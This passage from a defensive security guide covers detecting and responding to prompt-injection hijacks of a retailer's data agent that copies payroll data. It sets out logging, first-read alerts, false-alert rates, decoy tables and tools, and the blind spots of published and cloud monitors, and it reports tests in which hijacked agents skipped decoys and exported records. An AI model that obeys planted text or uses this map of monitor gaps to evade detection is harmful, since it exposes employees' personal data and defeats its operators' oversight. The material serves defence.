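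A hijacked agent can copy a payroll table within a minute, whereas an insider may collect data over several months. But a company can save every word its agent's model received, which is a more complete record than it can keep of what influenced an employee.

### What to log

An investigator needs to know who asked the question, what the agent read and where the results went:

| What to record | Where to get it | What it shows |
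|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Database's query log | Which agent ran the query |
| Requesting user and session number | Agent's software | Whose question it was, and which queries belong together |
| Tables read | Database's query log | Whether the agent had read them before |
| Volume, in rows and bytes | Database's query log | How much data the agent could have copied |
| Destination | Query log for tables and files, agent's software for chat, email and tickets | Who could read the result |
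| Text the agent had read beforehand | Agent's software | Where a planted instruction came from |

The agent's software should label every query with the session number and save an exact copy of the text under the same number. A pointer to the row is not enough, because a supplier could later edit or delete the note.

These records will contain personal data, and after a theft they may contain stolen data too, so only a few people, and no data agents, should be able to read them. If the company uses a language model to sort alerts, that model will also read the planted text, so it should have no tools and shouldn't be able to close an alert by itself.

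Google Cloud leaves most Data Access audit logs off by default. BigQuery's are on, but a company that also uses Cloud SQL, Google's service for conventional databases, has to enable that service's logs itself.

### Alerting on the first read of a table

A baseline is a record of an agent's normal behaviour, and the simplest useful one is the list of tables it has read. The retailer could run this query every hour to find tables that its agent read in the past hour but not in the rest of the past 90 days:

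```sql
SELECT t.project_id, t.dataset_id, t.table_id,
  MIN(creation_time) AS first_read
FROM `region-eu`.INFORMATION_SCHEMA.JOBS,
  UNNEST(referenced_tables) AS t
WHERE user_email = 'delivery-agent@shop.iam.gserviceaccount.com'
  AND creation_time >=
    TIMESTAMP_SUB(CURRENT_TIMESTAMP(), INTERVAL 90 DAY)
GROUP BY t.project_id, t.dataset_id, t.table_id
HAVING first_read >=
    TIMESTAMP_SUB(CURRENT_TIMESTAMP(), INTERVAL 1 HOUR);
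```

This would have flagged the payroll query within about an hour, long before the nightly job ran at 2 a.m. It would also flag a yearly report each January, so staff should tell the reviewers when to expect one.

Narrowing the agent's permissions makes the alert more useful by cutting the number of existing tables that can trigger it from 1,115 to 25, although staff may add more later. The payroll query would now fail, and the retailer should treat even one such failure as an alert, because an agent that summarises deliveries has no reason to query payroll.

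If the agent can read only the 60 tables it needs, it will soon have read them all and the first-read alert will be of little use. The baseline then has to describe how the agent uses those tables. For example, if the agent normally reads about 40 notes from the previous day, a session that reads 9,000 notes going back three years is unusual, even though the agent has read that table before.

### Why data agents read so many new tables

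Unlike an ordinary program, a data agent often has to search for the table that holds the answer. *Supporting Dynamic Agentic Workloads* (2025) calls this speculative querying and describes it as many tiny queries, each touching new columns or tables. In its example, an agent investigating late deliveries searches for tables with names containing "delivery" or "delay", then queries one of them to see whether it is useful.

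Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) measured this behaviour in *Supporting Our AI Overlords*. They gave OpenAI's o3 model 22 tasks that required combining data from two databases, and recorded two attempts at each. The agent ran an average of 12.67 SQL queries per attempt, of which 3.44 explored tables, 3.56 explored particular columns, and only 1.26 tried to answer the whole question. Looking at a few sample rows counts as reading a table, so an agent doing legitimate work can trigger a first-read alert by checking whether a table is relevant.

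When the researchers added hints, such as which column held the relevant information, the number of queries fell by 18% and table exploration by 14%. Good descriptions of the data can therefore reduce false alerts, but most of the exploration remained. The o3 model is old, and newer agents may explore more or less, so a company should measure how much its own agent explores.

Almost any agent would look suspicious against a baseline taken from human analysts, because agents use databases more heavily. *A Query Engine for the Agents* (2026) cites figures from Neon, a database company, where agents created 20 times as many database branches (working copies) as humans and rolled back changes 50 times as often.

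### How many alerts are false

Suppose the staff of a large company run 10,000 agent sessions a day, and the company keeps a separate baseline for each user. In 4% of sessions, the agent legitimately reads a table it hasn't read for that user before. The company suffers one hijack a month, and an alert on first reads catches 95% of hijacks. These figures are invented.

In a 30-day month, there are 300,000 sessions and 12,000 false alerts. The expected number of real alerts is 0.95, so about one alert in 12,600 is real. If each alert takes five minutes to check, checking them all takes 33 hours a day. Nobody will check that many carefully, so the real alert will probably go unnoticed.

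A more sensitive detector wouldn't help. Even if the rule caught every hijack, only one alert in 12,001 would be real. The company has to reduce the false alerts, which it can do by also requiring a new destination in the same session. Suppose 0.5% of the 12,000 legitimate sessions have one, and the combined rule catches 80% of hijacks:

| | First read | First read and new destination |
|---|---|---|
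| False alerts per month | 12,000 | 60 |
| Real alerts per month | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Share of alerts that are real | About 1 in 12,600 | About 1 in 76 |
| Missed hijacks per year | 0.6 | 2.4 |

Two alerts a day is manageable, but the combined rule misses about two more hijacks a year, so the company shouldn't use it for everything. The company should send an immediate alert whenever an agent reads payroll or another highly sensitive table for the first time, wherever the result goes. There should be few such alerts if the permissions are sensible.

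An indirect injection needs text from an outsider, so the rule can reduce false alerts further by ignoring sessions in which the agent had read no such text before the flagged action. If that left 12 of the 60 false alerts, about one alert in 16 would be real. The company would have to count anything in the agent's memory as possible outsider text, because the agent may have saved a planted instruction in an earlier session.

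### What published detectors achieve

Researchers have trained more elaborate detectors on records of agents' tool calls. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test sets that also included normal sessions. None of the evaluations checked how the detectors would perform if attacks were rarer.

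The researchers then tested several detectors themselves. One had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it had an 87.9% chance of ranking a random hijacked session above a random normal one. Guessing would score 0.5. The detector caught 77% of hijacks and flagged 19% of normal sessions. If 2% of sessions were hijacks, it would raise about 12 false alerts for every real one. If 0.1% were, only one alert in 250 would be real. In the invented company, where one session in 300,000 is a hijack, about one alert in 75,000 would be real, which is much worse than the first-read rule.

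Detectors trained on one benchmark were also no better than guessing on another, with AUROC scores between 0.47 and 0.52. Some had scored above 0.99 on the original benchmark, apparently because they had learned how its creators wrote the test data. A company should therefore ignore a vendor's accuracy figure until it has tested the product on its own agents.

AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta, did better on the second benchmark. It asks a language model whether each action pursues a goal the user didn't set, without showing the model the results of the agent's tool calls. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it caught 88% of hijacks and flagged 3.8% of normal sessions. But on the first benchmark it flagged 31% of normal sessions, partly because that test included harmless sessions designed to look suspicious.

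At the hypothetical company, only about one alert in 12,900 would be real, even with the better of those results. The monitor is more useful as a second check on the 60 sessions a month that a simpler rule flags. If the monitor's errors were independent of the rule's, between one in 28 and one in 4 of the sessions flagged by both would be real misuse, depending on which benchmark the company's sessions resembled. The true figure is probably closer to one in 28, because the sessions the rule flags already look unusual.

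*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) found that detectors work much better when they have the content of tool calls and responses. Detectors using only tool names and other metadata scored an AUROC of about 0.64, and adding the content raised this above 0.89. The attacked sessions came from one language model and the normal ones from eight, so the detectors may partly have learned to recognise that model. Still, content is likely to matter for data agents too, because they use the same "run query" tool for almost everything. Tool names therefore provide very little information, and a detector needs at least the tables involved and where the data is going.

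The choice of test tasks also affects a detector's score. Zavrak's metadata detector scored 0.90 on tasks that had appeared in training, but 0.64 on new tasks. The paper cites another detector that wrongly flagged 66.7% of normal sessions.

### Decoy tables

A decoy table contains invented data that no task needs, so any read of it is suspicious. Security researchers call this kind of planted data a honeytoken. *PHANTOM* (2026) traces the idea of dummy database records to the first formal description of honeytokens.

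The retailer could create a table called `deliveries.driver_pay`, fill it with the names and salaries of fictional drivers, and place it where the agent can list and read it. A hijacked agent looking for pay records would probably find it. The names and salaries could also serve as markers, as in the tests before release, and the nightly job could block publication of anything that contained one.

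*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) applies the same idea to tools. It adds fake tools with names such as `admin_shell`, treats any call to one as a confirmed injection, and claims "one hundred percent precision". Later experiments suggest that this is too confident. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, built a mock records service with a page that leaked a real access key, and told agents to steal the records. In two sessions with decoys elsewhere in the service, the agent ignored the decoys, took the real key and exported the records.

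Ghifiardi then replaced the leaked key with a fake one that would get its user blocked. In 20 sessions, 19 agents used the fake key and were cut off, and none exported any records. But removing the leaked key without replacing it also stopped all 20 thefts, so the fake key helped with detection but prevented no additional thefts. In another trial, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key used the fake one instead, so the system blocked it too.

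These agents ran on small models and were told to attack from the start, so the rates may not apply to a hijacked data agent. Still, the results suggest putting a decoy among the tables an attacker would want, since an agent that has found real payroll data has no reason to keep looking. The retailer should count innocent reads of the decoy for a few weeks before relying on the alert, because an exploring agent may sample it along with real tables. Even then, a read doesn't prove a hijack, but it justifies suspending the session while someone investigates.

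### Google's alerts for AI agents

Google's Security Command Center has a set of alerts, which it calls findings, for AI agents. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists them with their log sources and default severities. These are the most relevant to data theft:

| Finding | What it observes | Default severity | What the owner should add |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigQuery data exfiltration to external table | The agent saves or copies data outside the organisation | High | An alert for internal datasets that outsiders can read |
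| BigQuery data extraction | The agent exports data to an outside storage bucket or to the organisation's own public bucket | Low | A higher severity for agents that never need exports |
| BigQuery perimeter violation | The agent tries to access BigQuery data that a perimeter protects | Low | The perimeter itself, and a higher severity |
| Cloud SQL exfiltration (two findings) | The agent exports live data to an outside or public bucket | High | Cloud SQL's Data Access logs |
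| Excessive permission denied actions | The agent repeatedly tries to make changes that its permissions don't allow | Medium | An alert for a single refused read of sensitive data |

A perimeter violation is more serious than its "Low" severity rating suggests. The perimeter may have blocked the transfer, but an agent that attempted it may be following planted instructions and could still send data by another route. A badly configured pipeline can cause the same finding, so someone has to check the cause.

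According to Google Cloud's *Exfiltration* guide, the external-table finding includes the account, the SQL text, and the source and destination tables. It doesn't include the user's question or the text the agent had read, so the analyst needs the company's own session log for those.

All these findings are in preview and cover only agents deployed to Google's Agent Runtime. If the retailer runs its agent elsewhere under an ordinary service account, it has to use the general findings described in Google Cloud's *Overview of Event Threat Detection*. These general findings cover similar BigQuery transfers by any account, as well as data saved to Google Drive or to a public BigQuery resource. They require the Premium tier of Security Command Center.

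Google Cloud says findings generally appear within 15 minutes of the log entry. That would be fast enough to stop a copy waiting for a nightly job, but a direct transfer to an attacker's project would already be complete.

None of the agent findings would have caught the theft from the retailer, because the agent's copy stayed inside the project and the nightly job wasn't an agent. The retailer would have needed its own first-read alert. Google Cloud has a guide to collecting logs in one place and searching them, with sample queries a company can adapt.

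### AWS, Microsoft and other platforms

AWS launched GuardDuty AI Protection in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS Security Hub expands coverage to Microsoft Azure* (2026). The service builds a baseline of the models each account uses and the network addresses and software it uses to call them, according to AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types*. It flags departures from this baseline and unusually high use. This is a good way to detect a stolen credential. But a hijacked data agent calls its usual model from its usual address, and the baseline doesn't include the tables it reads.

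GuardDuty also reports direct prompt injection when a company has set up a Bedrock Guardrail, AWS's content filter, to look for it. It has no finding for indirect injection. Companies on AWS therefore have to build first-read alerts from their database logs.

Microsoft offers near-real-time alerts for agents built with Copilot Studio or Foundry, its agent-building products. Microsoft says threat detection for Foundry agents requires an Agent 365 licence. Its Defender software also combines signals from different products into a single incident, which could help an analyst connect an agent's query with a later email. For agents that it monitors through Microsoft 365, Microsoft tells administrators to check that audit logging and the Defender connector are working. Without them, a lack of alerts is not evidence that no misuse occurred.

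On Snowflake and Databricks, a company can build the first-read rule from the same access history and lineage tables it used to list what the agent had read.

### Responding to a suspected hijack

Suppose the retailer gets an alert at 9:40 a.m. that its delivery agent has read `hr.payroll` for the first time. The nightly job will publish the shared dataset at 2 a.m.

The retailer should suspend the agent's identity before investigating. It can disable the service account, cancel any queries still running, and then try a query as the agent to confirm that it fails. For a compromised agent identity on Agent Runtime, Google Cloud advises deleting the agent's instance. It also suggests revoking an account's roles until the investigation is complete. Revoking roles is the better first step because it is easy to reverse. The retailer should back up the logs and the agent's memory before deleting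 anything.

If the agent runs under an employee's account, the company should disconnect the agent and revoke its access tokens. Disabling the whole account would also stop an innocent employee from working.

Software can suspend an agent automatically if false alerts are rare. In a test on Google Cloud, Ghifiardi connected a decoy login to a system that blocked whoever used it. The attacker was first refused an export within about 0.3 seconds of the login, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. In the paper's design, a block lasts 15 minutes, which limits the harm from a mistake. Automatic suspension would suit a decoy alert, but not a rule that raises 400 false alerts a day.

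Suspending the agent doesn't stop the nightly job, so the retailer should pause the job too and let only the investigators access the shared dataset. It should also look for scheduled queries, data shares and public links that the agent may have created. It should leave the copied payroll table in place for now, because the table is evidence of what the agent took.

The session log shows what the agent had read before it queried payroll, and the investigator finds the supplier's note there. The investigation should also cover the time before 9:40, because the note may have caused earlier thefts that triggered no alert. If the note arrived six days ago, the investigator needs to find every session in which this or any other agent has read it since, and list what the agent read and wrote afterwards. If the company hasn't saved the text its agents read, it will have to examine every session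 since the agent's first unexplained read, and may never find the cause.

**Removing the planted text.** The retailer should save a copy of the planted paragraph where no agent can read it, then delete the original from the notes table. The agent may also have stored the text in summaries, search caches, chat history or long-term memory. Searching for the exact words will miss versions the model has reworded, so the investigator should check everything the affected sessions saved. If that is impractical, it's safer to clear all of the agent's memory. Staff should do this work with ordinary software, because another agent could follow the planted instructions while removing them. They should also label any backups that contain the paragraph, or someone may restore it later.

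**Establishing what data left.** The retailer may have stopped the attack before any data got out, so it should check the portal's download records, exports, emails, and any web addresses in the agent's answers. If the portal doesn't record downloads, the retailer should assume that suppliers took anything published there. Google Cloud suggests using its Sensitive Data Protection service to check whether the affected datasets contain sensitive information, but warns that this can be expensive. According to Google Cloud's *Exfiltration* guide for Cloud SQL exports, the finding also shows whether the agent exported a whole database or only some tables.

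If the agent read any passwords or access tokens, the retailer should replace them immediately, even if there is no sign that they left its systems. The retailer may also have to tell the regulator. Under UK and EU data protection law, an organisation generally has 72 hours after discovering a personal data breach to do this, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It can report what it knows and add details later.

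When the retailer restores the agent's access, it should replace the old role with one limited to the 60 tables the agent needs. It can restart the nightly job with a fixed list of tables and columns, and it should remove the hijacked session from the baseline. Before the agent is put back into use, testers should plant the supplier's paragraph and several rewritten versions of it in the test copy of the warehouse. They should check that the payroll query fails even when the model follows the planted instructions, and that the alert reaches someone who can suspend the agent.
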